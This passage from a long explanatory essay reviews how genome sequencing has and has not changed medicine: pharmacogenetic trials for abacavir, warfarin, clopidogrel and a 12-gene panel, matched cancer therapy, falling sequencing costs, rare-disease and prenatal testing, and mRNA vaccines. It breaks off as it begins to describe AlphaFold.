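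About 5.6 percent of the patients carried the variant, and 48 percent of carriers who took the drug had a confirmed reaction. Testing 1,000 people would therefore keep abacavir from 56 of them and prevent about 27 reactions. The other 29 would miss a drug they could have tolerated, which does little harm because there are other good HIV drugs. Holtzman and Marteau had warned that penetrance would be incomplete for common diseases. It is incomplete here too, but high enough to justify simply prescribing another drug.

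The test was adopted quickly. Researchers had linked the variant to the reaction in 2002, and regulators changed abacavir's label within months of the trial. Swen, van der Wouden and colleagues (2023), in *A 12-gene pharmacogenetic panel to prevent adverse drug reactions*, left abacavir out of their own trial because the drug's licence already required the test.

### The warfarin trials

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding. Doctors use a blood test called the INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots, to adjust the dose, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Variants in two genes explain more than a third of these differences among people of European ancestry. One is CYP2C9, whose enzyme breaks warfarin down, and the other is VKORC1, which encodes the drug's target.

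Two trials published together in 2013 tested whether knowing these variants helps doctors find the right dose. EU-PACT recruited 455 patients in Britain and Sweden. *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases and Its Current Progress* reports that patients with gene-guided doses spent 67.4 percent of the first 12 weeks in the target range, compared with 60.3 percent for the others. That is a difference of about six days. The patients with gene-guided doses also reached the range in 21 days instead of 29. COAG, an American trial with 1,015 patients, found no difference over four weeks. Patients spent 45.2 percent of the time in the range with genetic information and 45.4 percent without it.

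The trials disagreed partly because they dosed their control groups differently. In EU-PACT, control patients started on a fixed dose. In COAG, doctors calculated each control patient's dose from age and other clinical facts, which left less for genetic data to add. The starting doses also differed. COAG's doctors ignored CYP2C9 variants when setting the first day's dose, according to *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9*.

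Ancestry probably mattered as well. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* reports that 99 percent of EU-PACT's patients were white, while 27 percent of COAG's were African American. The dosing formulas left out several CYP2C9 variants important in people of African ancestry, according to *Cardiovascular precision medicine*. A patient with one of those variants would be dosed as if it were absent and could receive too much warfarin. Black patients in COAG did worse with genetic dosing, spending 35.2 percent of the time in the target range compared with 43.5 percent without it.

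A later trial, GIFT, enrolled 1,650 people having a hip or knee replaced. Like COAG, it compared genetic dosing with a clinical formula, but continued the genetic dosing for 11 days instead of five. The review *Warfarin* reports that 10.8 percent of the gene-guided group died or had a major bleed, a clot or an INR of 4 or more, compared with 14.7 percent of the control group. Most of the difference came from high INR readings, which are a warning sign and not an injury. Genetic dosing therefore seems to work, at least for white patients, but the benefit over a good clinical formula is small.

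By the time GIFT appeared in 2017, the question mattered much less, because drug companies had solved warfarin's dosing problem by replacing the drug. Since 2010 regulators have approved several anticoagulants that patients can take without regular INR tests, and *Clinical versus fixed warfarin dosing and the impact on quality of anticoagulation* describes these as the first choice for most patients.

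### Clopidogrel

Clopidogrel stops blood platelets from clumping, and doctors prescribe it after strokes and after placing a stent in a heart artery. Like codeine, it works only after the liver converts it. The enzyme CYP2C19 carries out most of clopidogrel's conversion. About 3 in 10 Europeans and 6 in 10 East Asians carry at least one nonworking copy of the gene for this enzyme. In 2010 the FDA added its most prominent kind of warning to the drug's label but did not require a genetic test.

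TAILOR-PCI, published in 2020, randomly assigned 5,302 stent patients to gene-guided treatment or to ordinary clopidogrel. Within a year, 4.0 percent of carriers in the guided group had a heart attack, a stroke or another event the trial counted, compared with 5.9 percent of carriers in the control group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The trial was designed to detect a halving of the risk, so it was too small to confirm a reduction of a third.

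In 2019 a Dutch-led trial, POPular Genetics, had tested whether noncarriers could safely take clopidogrel instead of a stronger drug that does not depend on CYP2C19. All control patients took the stronger drug, while most noncarriers in the guided group took clopidogrel. Bleeding occurred in 12.5 percent of the control group and 9.8 percent of the guided group, and deaths, heart attacks and strokes were no more common in the guided group. With the test, most patients could take a cheaper drug that causes less bleeding.

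The evidence is strongest for strokes. The Chinese trial CHANCE-2, published in 2021, followed 6,412 carriers who had just had a minor stroke or a brief warning stroke. Within 90 days, 7.6 percent of those on clopidogrel had another stroke, compared with 6.0 percent of those on the alternative, ticagrelor. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) now recommends testing stroke patients before they take clopidogrel. *Pharmacogenomics in the UK National Health Service* (McDermott, Tsakiroglou and colleagues, 2025) reports that NICE's economists calculated that testing would improve patients' health and save money.

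The National Health Service (NHS) is nevertheless introducing the test slowly. Tayside in Scotland was the first part of Britain to offer it routinely. In January 2025 the NHS in England was only piloting it at selected stroke centres. McDermott and colleagues calculate that testing all 100,000 eligible patients a year would add almost 8,500 tests a month and raise the workload of the NHS genetics laboratories by more than 30 percent.

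### A panel of 12 genes

A doctor who tests one gene for one prescription has to order another test for the next drug. A panel tests many genes at once, and doctors can reuse the results for the rest of the patient's life. Swen and colleagues tested such a panel in PREPARE, a trial in seven European countries. They looked for 50 variants in 12 genes in patients who were starting one of 39 drugs, including statins, antidepressants and cancer drugs.

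The researchers assigned whole countries to gene-guided prescribing or ordinary care and switched each to the other approach after 19 months. In the guided periods, doctors received patients' genetic test results within a week, along with advice from Dutch guidelines, and followed the advice about 70 percent of the time. In the control periods, laboratories tested the patients only after the 12-week follow-up. About a quarter of all patients had an "actionable" result, meaning the guidelines recommended changing their treatment.

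Among patients with an actionable result, 152 of 725 in the guided group (21.0 percent) had a significant side effect, compared with 231 of 833 in the control group (27.7 percent). The risk was therefore 24 percent lower in the guided group. Swen and colleagues reported a 30 percent reduction, a figure based on the odds ratio.

The psychiatric geneticist David Curtis (2023), in *Large, real-world study of pharmacogenetic testing to guide treatment*, used the published totals to work out what happened to everyone else:

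| Result of the gene test | Gene-guided group with side effects | Control group with side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | 21.0 percent | 27.7 percent |
| Not actionable | 21.7 percent | 28.8 percent |

Side effects fell just as much in patients whose test results gave no reason to change their treatment. Patients and doctors knew who was getting gene-guided treatment, and the trial relied on patients to report side effects. Curtis suspects that patients who thought their prescription had been fitted to their genes were less likely to blame it for a symptom. He also points out that in the control group, patients whose results would have called for a change in treatment had no more side effects than the other patients.

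That last comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the two groups were taking different drugs, some much more toxic than others. The drugs differed because whether a result is actionable depends on the drug as well as the gene.

Swen and colleagues have another explanation for the apparent benefit in patients without actionable results. The mix of drugs changed between the two periods because some clinics joined partway through and the trial capped the number of patients on each drug. According to McDermott and colleagues, one of whom also worked on PREPARE, the benefit in these patients disappeared when the team adjusted for this change. The explanation may well be right, but if a change in the mix of drugs could create a false gap of 7 percentage points in this group, it could also account for much of the similar gap in patients with actionable results. The case for the panel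 therefore depends on a statistical adjustment that the researchers made after they had seen the results.

PREPARE also did not measure whether the drugs still worked. Curtis notes that a lower dose of a statin may cause fewer side effects but prevent fewer heart attacks. A Scottish pilot trial, *PHOENIX*, will avoid some of PREPARE's weaknesses by randomising individual patients and having assessors judge outcomes without knowing who had gene-guided care.

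### Gene tests in ordinary practice

In 2003 a British government white paper named pharmacogenetics as the area of genetics likely to have the "greatest impact" in the "shorter term". By January 2025, gene tests were available in England for about ten drugs or groups of drugs, according to McDermott and colleagues. International guidelines cover more than 100 pairs of genes and drugs. In the United States, 27 institutions had pharmacogenetic programmes by 2019, according to *Translating pharmacogenomics into clinical decisions*, and one of them, Vanderbilt, had tested more than 10,000 patients. Most of the 27 were large hospital systems with their own laboratories and software.

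One obstacle is that someone has to pay for a panel test at the start, but its benefit is spread over decades of prescriptions by different doctors. McDermott and colleagues found no study of whether panel testing by family doctors would be worth the cost to the NHS. *Pharmacogenomics for Primary Care* reports doubts about who should pay, and disagreement over whether doctors or pharmacists should be responsible for the results.

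Few doctors have any training in reading genetic reports. This hardly matters in rare diseases, because specialists handle the results, but family doctors and doctors on busy hospital wards write most prescriptions. British doctors told researchers that they would use genetic results if the advice appeared on screen as they wrote a prescription, but would mostly ignore a conventional laboratory report. Hospitals and family practices use many different record systems and still have no agreed format for sharing genetic data.

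Doctors with the training and software to use a genetic test result also need it in time to choose the drug. A stroke patient needs the right drug within days, and a newborn with a suspected infection needs antibiotics within about an hour. One of the usual antibiotics, gentamicin, can permanently deafen babies with a particular genetic variant. A team in Manchester developed a 26-minute bedside test for the variant and showed in 2022 that nurses could use it without delaying treatment. Testing people before they need a drug would also solve the problem, but the NHS hardly does this yet.

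Genetic tests can also mispredict a patient's response to a drug, because some medicines block the enzymes that process others. A patient with normal genes may then respond like someone with a faulty copy. The antidepressant paroxetine, for example, blocks the enzyme CYP2D6. *Phenoconversion in pharmacogenomics* (Marshall, 2026) advises pharmacists to consider a patient's other medicines and organ health as well as the genetic result.

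England is now trying panels on a larger scale. In an NHS pilot called PROGRESS, 9.8 percent of patients had a variant that called for switching a prescribed drug, and one in four had a medicine changed (Bone, 2026, *Nine in ten patients had ‘clinically relevant’ genetic variation in pharmacogenomics pilot*). These figures show that doctors will act on the results, but they don't yet show that patients are healthier for it. NHS England plans to start further pilots in early 2027 and extend them in phases to every region (Bone, in a November report on the plans).

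### Imatinib

A real success supported the forecast about cancer. When Clinton mentioned new drugs for leukaemia at the White House, the most promising one in trials was imatinib, which treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an unusually small chromosome in the cells of patients with this disease. Others later showed that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces, joining parts of two genes, BCR and ABL. The protein made from the fused gene constantly signals the cell to divide.

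Imatinib blocks that protein. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001, three months after the draft genome papers were published. About 83 percent of the patients who started on imatinib in the main trial were alive ten years later. Before the drug, patients lived about five years on average. *Estimation of the Percentage of US Patients With Cancer Who Benefit* (Marquart, Chen and Prasad, 2018) traces the wider interest in genome-driven cancer treatment to the first reports of imatinib.

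Imatinib did not need the genome sequence, because the faulty chromosome was visible under a microscope, and getting from the chromosome's discovery to an approved drug took 41 years. It was still natural to expect that sequencing would turn up a similar target in most other cancers.

### Why most tumours are harder to treat

Chronic myeloid leukaemia is unusually simple. In its early phase, nearly every patient has the same driver mutation (a mutation that makes a cancer grow), and that mutation alone sustains the disease. A 2020 analysis of more than 2,600 cancer genomes found an average of four or five driver mutations per tumour, so blocking the effect of one may leave the others still driving growth.

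Many drivers also make poor drug targets. Imatinib blocks an overactive protein, but the most common mutations in cancer disable p53, a protein that normally stops damaged cells from dividing. Designing a drug to restore a missing function is much harder. Some targets that once looked hopeless have become treatable. In 2021, for example, the FDA approved the first drug for one form of the growth protein KRAS. But four in five lung cancer patients have no targetable fault in the genes EGFR or ALK, according to *Conditionally Reprogrammed Cells and Robotic High-Throughput Screening for Precision Cancer Therapy*.

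The same mutation can also behave differently in different organs. About half of melanomas have a particular mutation in the gene BRAF, and the drug vemurafenib shrinks about half of those tumours. Some bowel cancers have the same mutation, but only one of 21 such patients given vemurafenib responded. Bowel cancer cells react to the drug by switching on another growth signal through EGFR, so doctors have to block both BRAF and EGFR.

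Even when a drug works, resistance usually follows. It takes at least a billion cell divisions to produce a tumour of a billion cells, which is about the size of a grape. Suppose that one division in 100 million creates a mutation that defeats the drug. The expected number of such mutations before treatment begins is then

10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10.

The drug kills the sensitive cells, and the resistant ones multiply. Lung cancers with EGFR mutations typically started growing again after about ten months on the first drugs of this kind, and in about half of them a second EGFR mutation was blocking the drug. Chemists made a new drug to overcome that mutation, but tumours became resistant to it too. Giving two drugs at once can help, because far fewer cells resist both, but patients often cannot tolerate the combined side effects.

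### How many patients have a matching drug

Marquart and colleagues estimated how many Americans with advanced cancer could benefit from drugs that target a mutation found by a genomic test. For each drug, they multiplied the number of deaths from that cancer by the share of tumours with the mutation, and then by the share of those tumours that shrink on the drug. For example, of 159,480 lung cancer deaths in 2013, about 85 percent were from the type relevant to the drug afatinib, and about 15 percent of those tumours had the EGFR mutation, so 20,334 people could have taken the drug. About half of them, 10,248, would have responded, or 1.8 percent of everyone who died of cancer that year.

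Haslam, Kim and Prasad (2021), in *Updated estimates of eligibility for and response to genome-targeted oncology drugs*, repeated the calculation with newer approvals.

| Estimate | Year | Eligible for a matched drug | Expected to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marquart and colleagues | 2006 | 5.1 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Marquart and colleagues | 2018 | 8.3 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Haslam and colleagues | 2018 | 8.8 percent | 5.5 percent |
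| Haslam and colleagues | 2020 | 13.6 percent | 7.0 percent |

Vinay Prasad, who worked on both studies, is a well-known critic of weak evidence for cancer drugs, but most of the studies' assumptions favour the drugs. Both teams assumed that every patient was tested and received the most effective drug as soon as it was approved. A response means the tumour shrank by at least about 30 percent, even temporarily. The median response in 2020 lasted 17.6 months. For many of the drugs, nobody had shown that patients lived longer.

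The method uses deaths to count patients, so it understates the benefit by missing people whose drugs keep them alive. Chronic myeloid leukaemia is the greatest success of matched treatment, but it hardly appears in the totals because only about 1,100 Americans died of it in 2018, while more than 8,000 were diagnosed with it.

Haslam and colleagues also counted drugs that doctors choose with a genomic test but that do not act on the mutation itself. With these included, 27.3 percent of patients were eligible in 2020 and 11.1 percent would respond. More recent figures come from studies that used other methods. *The patient journey and guideline-concordant care in colorectal cancer* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which 31.6 percent of tumours had a marker that helps doctors choose a standard treatment. It also cites a pooled analysis of about 55,000 tumours in which 15 percent of patients received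 a matched drug and a quarter of those responded, which is fewer than 4 in 100 of the people tested.

Over the same period, checkpoint inhibitors helped more people. These drugs release the immune system to attack a tumour, and doctors often prescribe them without looking for a particular mutation. By a similar calculation, about 12 percent of American cancer patients would have responded to one in 2018.

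### Trials of matching as a strategy

Each approved drug has evidence for a particular mutation in a particular type of cancer. A bolder idea is to sequence any advanced tumour and give whichever drug matches it, even if doctors normally use that drug for a different cancer. SHIVA, a French randomised trial published in 2015, tested this idea. Eight centres enrolled 741 patients whose cancers had stopped responding to standard treatment. They found a matching drug for 293 patients and randomised 195 of them. According to *Mutational Landscape and Actionable Target Rates on Advanced Stage Refractory Cancer Patients*, 99 received a matched drug and 96 received the treatment their doctor thought best. The cancer progressed after a median of 2.3 months with matching and 2.0 months without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

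SHIVA offered only ten drug regimens, and many of its matches were weak by later standards. We can infer little from the result about drugs such as imatinib, which had already proved effective in a particular disease. But it does show that a drug aimed at the same pathway as a tumour's mutation does not necessarily help the patient.

The US National Cancer Institute ran a larger trial, NCI-MATCH, which tested the tumours of almost 6,000 patients from 2015. It found a matching drug for 38 percent of them but treated only 18 percent, according to *The functional imperative in high-grade glioma*. Many of the matched patients who were not treated were too ill or did not meet the conditions for their drug. Each drug had its own small group of patients and no control group. By 2023, 27 of these groups had results, and 7 had met the target of tumours shrinking in at least 16 percent of patients.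 Those seven were useful leads, but most matches that had seemed reasonable in the laboratory failed in patients.

### What more testing could achieve

Hospitals have been slow to test tumours even where good drugs exist. ASCP's *Only A Third Of Patients With Advanced Cancer Had Molecular Testing* (2025) reports on a study of 26,000 Americans with advanced cancer, which found that 35 percent had received comprehensive genomic profiling. The rate rose only from 32 to 39 percent over the study period. *Precision Oncology* (2025) attributes the low rate to cost, gaps in doctors' education, and delays in getting tissue to a laboratory, especially at the community clinics that treat most North American patients.

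Patients can lose their chance of treatment because of the delays. *Availability of genome-matched therapy based on clinical practice* followed 653 patients who had full profiling. Only 9.5 percent could get a matched drug. The researchers examined the barriers for 178 patients, and 21 of them missed out solely because their health had become too poor.

The 2020 estimate gives a rough idea of how much slow adoption matters. If every patient had the right test and drug, 7 percent would respond. If only 35 percent of patients had the test, and the rest had no chance of a match, the figure would be

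0.35 × 7.0 = 2.5 percent.

Universal testing would then help another 4 or 5 patients in every 100. The real gain would be smaller, because many patients who don't get full profiling still get cheaper tests for the most important mutations. The other 93 in every 100 would need drugs that did not exist in 2020, or drugs that kept working for longer.

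## Uses that came early or were not foreseen

Some parts of genomics moved faster than their supporters expected. Sequencing became cheap long before Collins thought it would, and some of its uses reached patients within a few years or even months. A few of those uses did not appear in the best-known forecasts.

### The price of a genome

Illumina (2014) announced the $1,000 genome on 14 January 2014, sixteen years before Collins's date of 2030.

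Only a very large laboratory could sequence a genome for $1,000. Bio-IT World's *What You Need to Know About Illumina's New Sequencers* (2014) breaks that figure down into just under $800 for chemicals, $135 for depreciation of the machines and $65 for labour and sample preparation. Illumina sold the machines in sets of at least ten, starting at $10 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *Does Illumina Have the First $1,000 Genome?* (2014). At $135 a genome, a buyer would have to sequence about 74,000 genomes to cover $10 million, or more than 18,000 a year over the four years Illumina assumed.

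Since 2001, NHGRI has tracked the cost of sequencing a genome at the centres it funds. That cost first fell below $1,000 in February 2019. The table uses figures from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. The last column shows what a genome would have cost if sequencing had become cheaper only as fast as computing does under Moore's law.

| Date | Cost per genome | Cost at the pace of Moore's law |
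|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $11.9 million |
| October 2009 | $70,333 | $6.0 million |
| January 2012 | $7,666 | $2.7 million |
| January 2015 | $3,970 | $965,000 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | $744,000 |
| February 2019 | $989 | $241,000 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $78,000 |

Moore's law halves the cost about every two years, so after t years a genome would cost

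C(t) = $95.3 million × 2^(−t/2).

At the rate of Moore's law, the cost of sequencing a human genome would have taken about 33 years from 2001 to fall to $1,000, reaching it in 2034. Collins's forecast was slightly more optimistic than that, which was about as optimistic as the evidence of 2001 could support. For the next six years the cost fell only a little faster than Moore's law, and then it fell about a hundredfold in two years.

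The sudden drop came from a new kind of machine. The older machines read fragments of 500 to 600 letters through thin glass tubes, relatively few at a time. The new ones fix huge numbers of short fragments to a surface, add fluorescent letters that pair with them, and photograph the whole surface after each step. By 2014 one run of an Illumina machine could read six billion clusters of fragments. NHGRI calculates the cost of a genome as

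cost per genome = cost per million letters × 3,000 × coverage,

where 3,000 is the length of the genome in millions of letters and coverage is the average number of times the machine reads each position. In October 2007 a million letters cost $397 and six-fold coverage was enough, which gives $7.1 million. By April 2008 a million letters cost $15. The fragments were much shorter, however, so each position needed 30 readings, and a genome cost $1.35 million. The raw cost had fallen 26-fold in six months and the cost of a genome about five-fold.

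Short fragments are useful mainly because a computer can match them to an existing human sequence. Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the first genome, though expensive, made later ones cheap to sequence. The sequencing centres also saved money by working on a large scale and using fewer chemicals. The last steep drop in the table, in 2015, came from running many machines in parallel.

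Forecasts of the cost of sequencing a genome improved once someone had a plan for reducing it. In early 2004 the NIH hoped to cut the cost by a factor of 10,000 in ten years, to about $1,000, according to The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*. That October, NHGRI (2004) announced $38 million in grants for new sequencing methods and expected some of these methods to bring the cost down to about $100,000 within five years. The cost passed $100,000 almost exactly five years later, and Illumina announced a $1,000 genome just before the ten years were up. The grants helped make these forecasts come true, but the forecasters also knew which methods were in development.

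Companies now quote much lower prices. Illumina's *Leadership perspectives* (2025) puts a genome at around $200. In February, Element Biosciences (2026) announced a benchtop machine that would sequence one for $100, and in October Ultima Genomics (2026) advertised a "$60 genome". Sellers' figures need some caution, since the Chinese company MGI claimed a $100 genome in 2020, when NHGRI's centres were spending $500 to $700. Patients also pay more than the laboratory's cost. Human Longevity (2026), which Craig Venter co-founded, sells a clinical-grade genome to consumers for $599.

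### A cheap tool and a slow effect

In 2004 NHGRI said it wanted to cut the cost of sequencing a genome to $1,000 so that doctors could sequence individual patients as part of their care. Collins said this would eventually "revolutionize the practice of medicine". In 2010 he saw increasing merit in storing everyone's complete genome in their medical records. The price has since fallen well below $1,000, but most people have never had their genome sequenced.

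NHGRI's *Cost Categories* shows that the figures for sequencing costs include labour, chemicals and machines but exclude identifying variants and interpreting them. Those are the steps that matter to a doctor, and their cost has not fallen a hundred-thousandfold, as the cost of sequencing has.

Further price cuts also help less and less once a tool is no longer the main expense. Sequencing 10,000 patients to look for a drug target would have cost about $950 billion at the September 2001 price, so nobody could have done it. At the May 2022 price it would cost about $5 million, or 0.2 percent of the estimated $2.6 billion cost of a new drug, so making sequencing free would save a drug company very little more.

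Roderic Guigó, a Spanish bioinformatician who worked on the genome project, said something similar in Ara's *The human genome, 25 years later* (2026). He said the effect on people's lives had been important but less extraordinary than promised, because scientists had underestimated how complicated the genome's instructions are to interpret.

### Diagnosing rare diseases

Children with rare diseases were among the first patients to benefit from cheap sequencing. Most of these diseases affect so few people that a doctor may never have seen a case. Sequencing checks all the genes at once, while testing one suspected gene after another can take years.

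The hard part is finding the harmful variant among the four or five million places where a typical person differs from the reference genome. Laboratories first discard variants that are common in healthy people, since these cannot explain a severe rare disease. If they also have the parents' DNA, they can look for variants that are new in the child. A child usually has only about 70 of these, with one or two in the coding parts of genes. Laboratories also look for genes where the child inherited a faulty copy from each parent. Finally, they check whether faults in any of the remaining genes are known to cause symptoms like the child's.

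England tested this approach in a pilot for its 100,000 Genomes Project, which Damian Smedley and his colleagues reported in November 2021. They sequenced 4,660 people from 2,183 families whose illnesses the health service could not explain. The patients had been ill for a median of more than six years, with a median of 68 hospital visits. Sequencing led to a diagnosis in 25 percent of the families, and in 40 to 55 percent of patients with some conditions, such as intellectual disability and disorders of sight or hearing.

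In 100 families like these, about 25 would get a diagnosis, and for about 6 of them it would immediately change treatment or monitoring. One patient, a ten-year-old girl, had made more than 300 hospital visits over seven years. Her diagnosis led to a bone marrow transplant that cured her. For most of the other families who got a diagnosis, it ended the search and told the parents whether their next child was at risk.

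Ivo Gut, who directs Spain's national centre for genomic analysis, told Ara that sequencing now finds the responsible gene in about half of cases. The English figure is lower partly because the patients had already had the usual tests, so the group included fewer easy cases. Gut gave the example of Imerslund-Gräsbeck syndrome, which affects about six children in a million and prevents them from absorbing vitamin B12. Once doctors know the cause, high doses of the vitamin can bring a rapid recovery.

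Better sequencing should solve some of the remaining cases. In August 2026 the consortium behind the gap-free genome of 2022 published the first complete genome of a living person, with the chromosomes inherited from each parent separated. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *科學家重建首個活人完整基因組* (2026), such a genome now costs about $5,000. Adam Phillippy, a senior scientist on the project, hopes complete genomes will help with the more than half of rare-disease cases in which doctors may still find no genetic cause.

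Many cases remain unsolved because researchers cannot yet interpret the DNA sequence, rather than because part of it is missing. In 2018 Caroline Wright and her colleagues reanalyzed data from 1,133 British children with developmental disorders. The share with a diagnosis rose to 40 percent, from 27 percent about three years earlier, largely because researchers had linked more genes to disease and had better ways of filtering genetic variants.

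### Sequencing healthy newborns

The next step is to sequence newborns' genomes to find treatable diseases before the babies become ill. Laboratories already test drops of blood from newborns' heels for a limited list of conditions. England's Generation Study began recruiting in 2024 and aims to sequence 100,000 babies and check for more than 200 conditions. In June 2025 the government said it wanted to offer sequencing to every newborn within ten years. GUARDIAN, a New York study, reported in 2024 that 3.7 percent of its first 4,000 babies had a positive result, mostly for G6PD deficiency, a common and usually manageable enzyme disorder.

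In 2026 these programmes still run alongside the heel-prick test and have not replaced it. Interpretation is harder than in a sick child, whose symptoms help to show which variant matters. A healthy baby has no symptoms, so the result is a forecast and depends on penetrance. Small error rates also add up when a laboratory checks many conditions. If a test for one condition wrongly flags 1 healthy baby in 10,000, tests for 200 conditions will wrongly flag about

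200 × 1/10,000 = 2 percent

of babies, or 2,000 in a study of 100,000. Researchers will need years of follow-up to find out whether early treatment of the true cases outweighs the worry and extra tests for the others.

### A blood test in pregnancy

Collins's list for 2010 included genetic testing of embryos but not a blood test for pregnant women, which reached far more people.

In 1997 Dennis Lo and his colleagues discovered that a pregnant woman's blood contains loose fragments of DNA from the pregnancy. The fragments come from the placenta and typically make up about 10 percent of the loose DNA in her blood. In 2008 Lo's group and Stephen Quake's group at Stanford showed that counting such fragments could reveal Down's syndrome, in which a baby has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. If a share f of the fragments comes from the pregnancy, the extra copy raises the number from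 chromosome 21 by a factor of

1 + f/2,

which is 5 percent when f is 10 percent. An increase that small is only visible in a very large sample. Among a million fragments, about 13,000 normally come from chromosome 21, and chance alone typically changes this by about 115. Down's syndrome would add about 650. Laboratories therefore needed both cheap sequencing, to read a million fragments per patient, and a reference genome, to tell which chromosome each one came from.

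Sequenom began selling a prenatal DNA test for Down's syndrome in the United States in October 2011. By late 2017, four to six million women had taken such a test. In a 2015 trial sponsored by a company that sold one, Mary Norton and her colleagues compared it with standard screening in 15,841 pregnancies. The DNA test detected all 38 cases of Down's syndrome and wrongly flagged 9 other pregnancies. Standard screening detected 30 cases and wrongly flagged 854.

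Doctors could adopt the test quickly because they already screened for Down's syndrome, counselled parents and confirmed positive results by taking a sample from the womb. Taking the sample carries a small risk of miscarriage, so reducing false positives directly benefits patients. Companies then extended the test to much rarer conditions, for which positive results were less reliable. *The New York Times* reported in January 2022 that positive results for five disorders caused by small missing pieces of chromosomes were wrong about 85 percent of the time. When a condition is very rare, even a fairly accurate test produces more false positives than true ones.

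### From a virus sequence to a vaccine

On 11 January 2020 Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai and its Australian collaborator Edward Holmes published the genome of a new coronavirus from Wuhan, which was about 30,000 letters long. Within two days the World Health Organization had posted instructions for a laboratory test, and Moderna and the NIH had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received that vaccine on 16 March. Britain authorised a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. The fastest previous vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years.

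Both vaccines contain messenger RNA that a person's cells use to make the spike protein found on the surface of the virus. The immune system then learns to recognise that protein. A company mainly needs the protein's sequence to make such a vaccine, so it can start work before it has a sample of the virus.

This was possible only because scientists had spent decades on the other steps. Researchers had shown in 1990 that injected RNA could make mice produce a protein, but RNA also caused inflammation. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 that changing one of its chemical letters largely prevented the inflammation. Other groups developed the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells. Researchers studying the related viruses that caused the SARS and MERS outbreaks of 2003 and 2012 had identified the spike as the right target. By 2017 Barney Graham, Jason McLellan and their colleagues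 had also found that two small changes keep the MERS spike in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize, and they used the same changes in 2020.

The trials were fast for other reasons. Governments ordered doses in advance, so companies could build up production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped trial phases that they would normally run one after another. The pandemic itself also helped, because so many people were catching the virus. In the main Pfizer trial, about 18,000 people in each group counted toward the result. There were 8 cases of covid-19 among the vaccinated and 162 among those on placebo, which gives an effectiveness of about

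1 − 8/162 = 95 percent.

The trial needed less than four months to collect these cases. A vaccine against a rare infection would have needed years.

A genome sequence alone is not enough to produce a vaccine. Scientists published the HIV genome in 1985, and there is still no approved HIV vaccine. The virus mutates quickly and hides in the DNA of the body's own cells, and the immune system almost never clears it. By contrast, most people recover from covid-19, which suggested from the start that a vaccine could work.

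Sequencing also has simpler uses in infectious disease. Laboratories had shared more than 15 million coronavirus genomes by 2023, which allowed health officials to spot new variants such as Omicron within weeks. In 2017 England began routinely sequencing tuberculosis bacteria to see which drugs would work. The usual method, growing the bacteria with each drug, can take weeks longer.

### Why these uses moved quickly

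In rare-disease diagnosis, prenatal testing and the tracking of viruses, the sequence is almost the answer. A doctor who wants to know which gene is faulty, or whether there is an extra chromosome, can use the result without a new drug. The covid-19 vaccines and the gene-editing treatment for KJ did require new products, but most of the later steps were ready when the sequence arrived. Tumour sequencing falls in between, because it helps only when a matching drug already exists.

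This pattern is easy to find among selected successes, so it needs checking against cases that went badly. Haemochromatosis seems to contradict it, because doctors had both a test and a treatment, but low penetrance was an obstacle to screening everyone. Warfarin is also a difficult case, because doctors could easily change the dose, but the gene test added little to a clinical formula. So the later steps must exist, and the sequence must also predict something reliably and clearly better than the existing method does.

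### Testing the First Law of Technology

Collins's First Law of Technology is better known as Amara's law, after the American forecaster Roy Amara. For treatments, the genome record supports the law's first half, that people overestimate short-term effects. Collins wrote that they "invariably" do so, but there were exceptions. He underestimated how fast sequencing would become cheap, and NHGRI's five-year forecast of 2004 was about right.

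The second half of Amara's law, that people underestimate long-term effects, has less support. Some long-term forecasts, such as gene-based treatments for most diseases by 2040, were so ambitious that the results could hardly exceed them. The best evidence for underestimation is the uses that few people foresaw, such as the blood test in pregnancy. But counting those uses automatically favours the law, because any benefit exceeds a forecast of none.

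A fair test would use forecasts in numbers, made by the same people at the same time for both near and distant dates. For each forecast, the error could be

E = log(actual effect ÷ forecast effect).

The law predicts that E will be negative for near dates and positive for distant ones. Testing this requires measuring the same effect at every date, such as the number of patients whose treatment changed because of a genetic result. The sample also has to include technologies that failed, because people usually quote the law about those that eventually succeeded.

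Genomics offers only a partial test. The forecast Collins gave HealthDay in 2010 extends to 2030, but neither he nor most of the other forecasters of 2000 and 2010 said how many patients the revolution would help. Without such numbers, nobody can show that they underestimated the long-term effect.

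## AlphaFold and drugs designed with AI

AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, is the AI milestone scientists most often compare with the genome. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented the program's results in November 2020. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. As with the genome, scientists had nearly finished a well-defined task, and many people expected new medicines to follow.

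### What AlphaFold predicts

The chain of amino acids in a protein usually folds into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. For decades researchers worked out these shapes by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays at them, which could take years and often failed. By 2022 they had 150,000 to 170,000 structures, which covered fewer than 20 percent of human proteins, according to Prospect's *DeepMind has predicted the shape of every protein known to science* (2022).

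The only input AlphaFold needs is the order of a protein's amino acids. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and looks for pairs of amino acids that tend to change together over evolution. Such pairs probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to compensate for a change in the other. A neural network trained on known structures uses this information to predict the position of each atom, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. Many of the related sequences come from genome projects, so AlphaFold depends on cheap sequencing.

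DeepMind tested the program in CASP, a blind contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give each team the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

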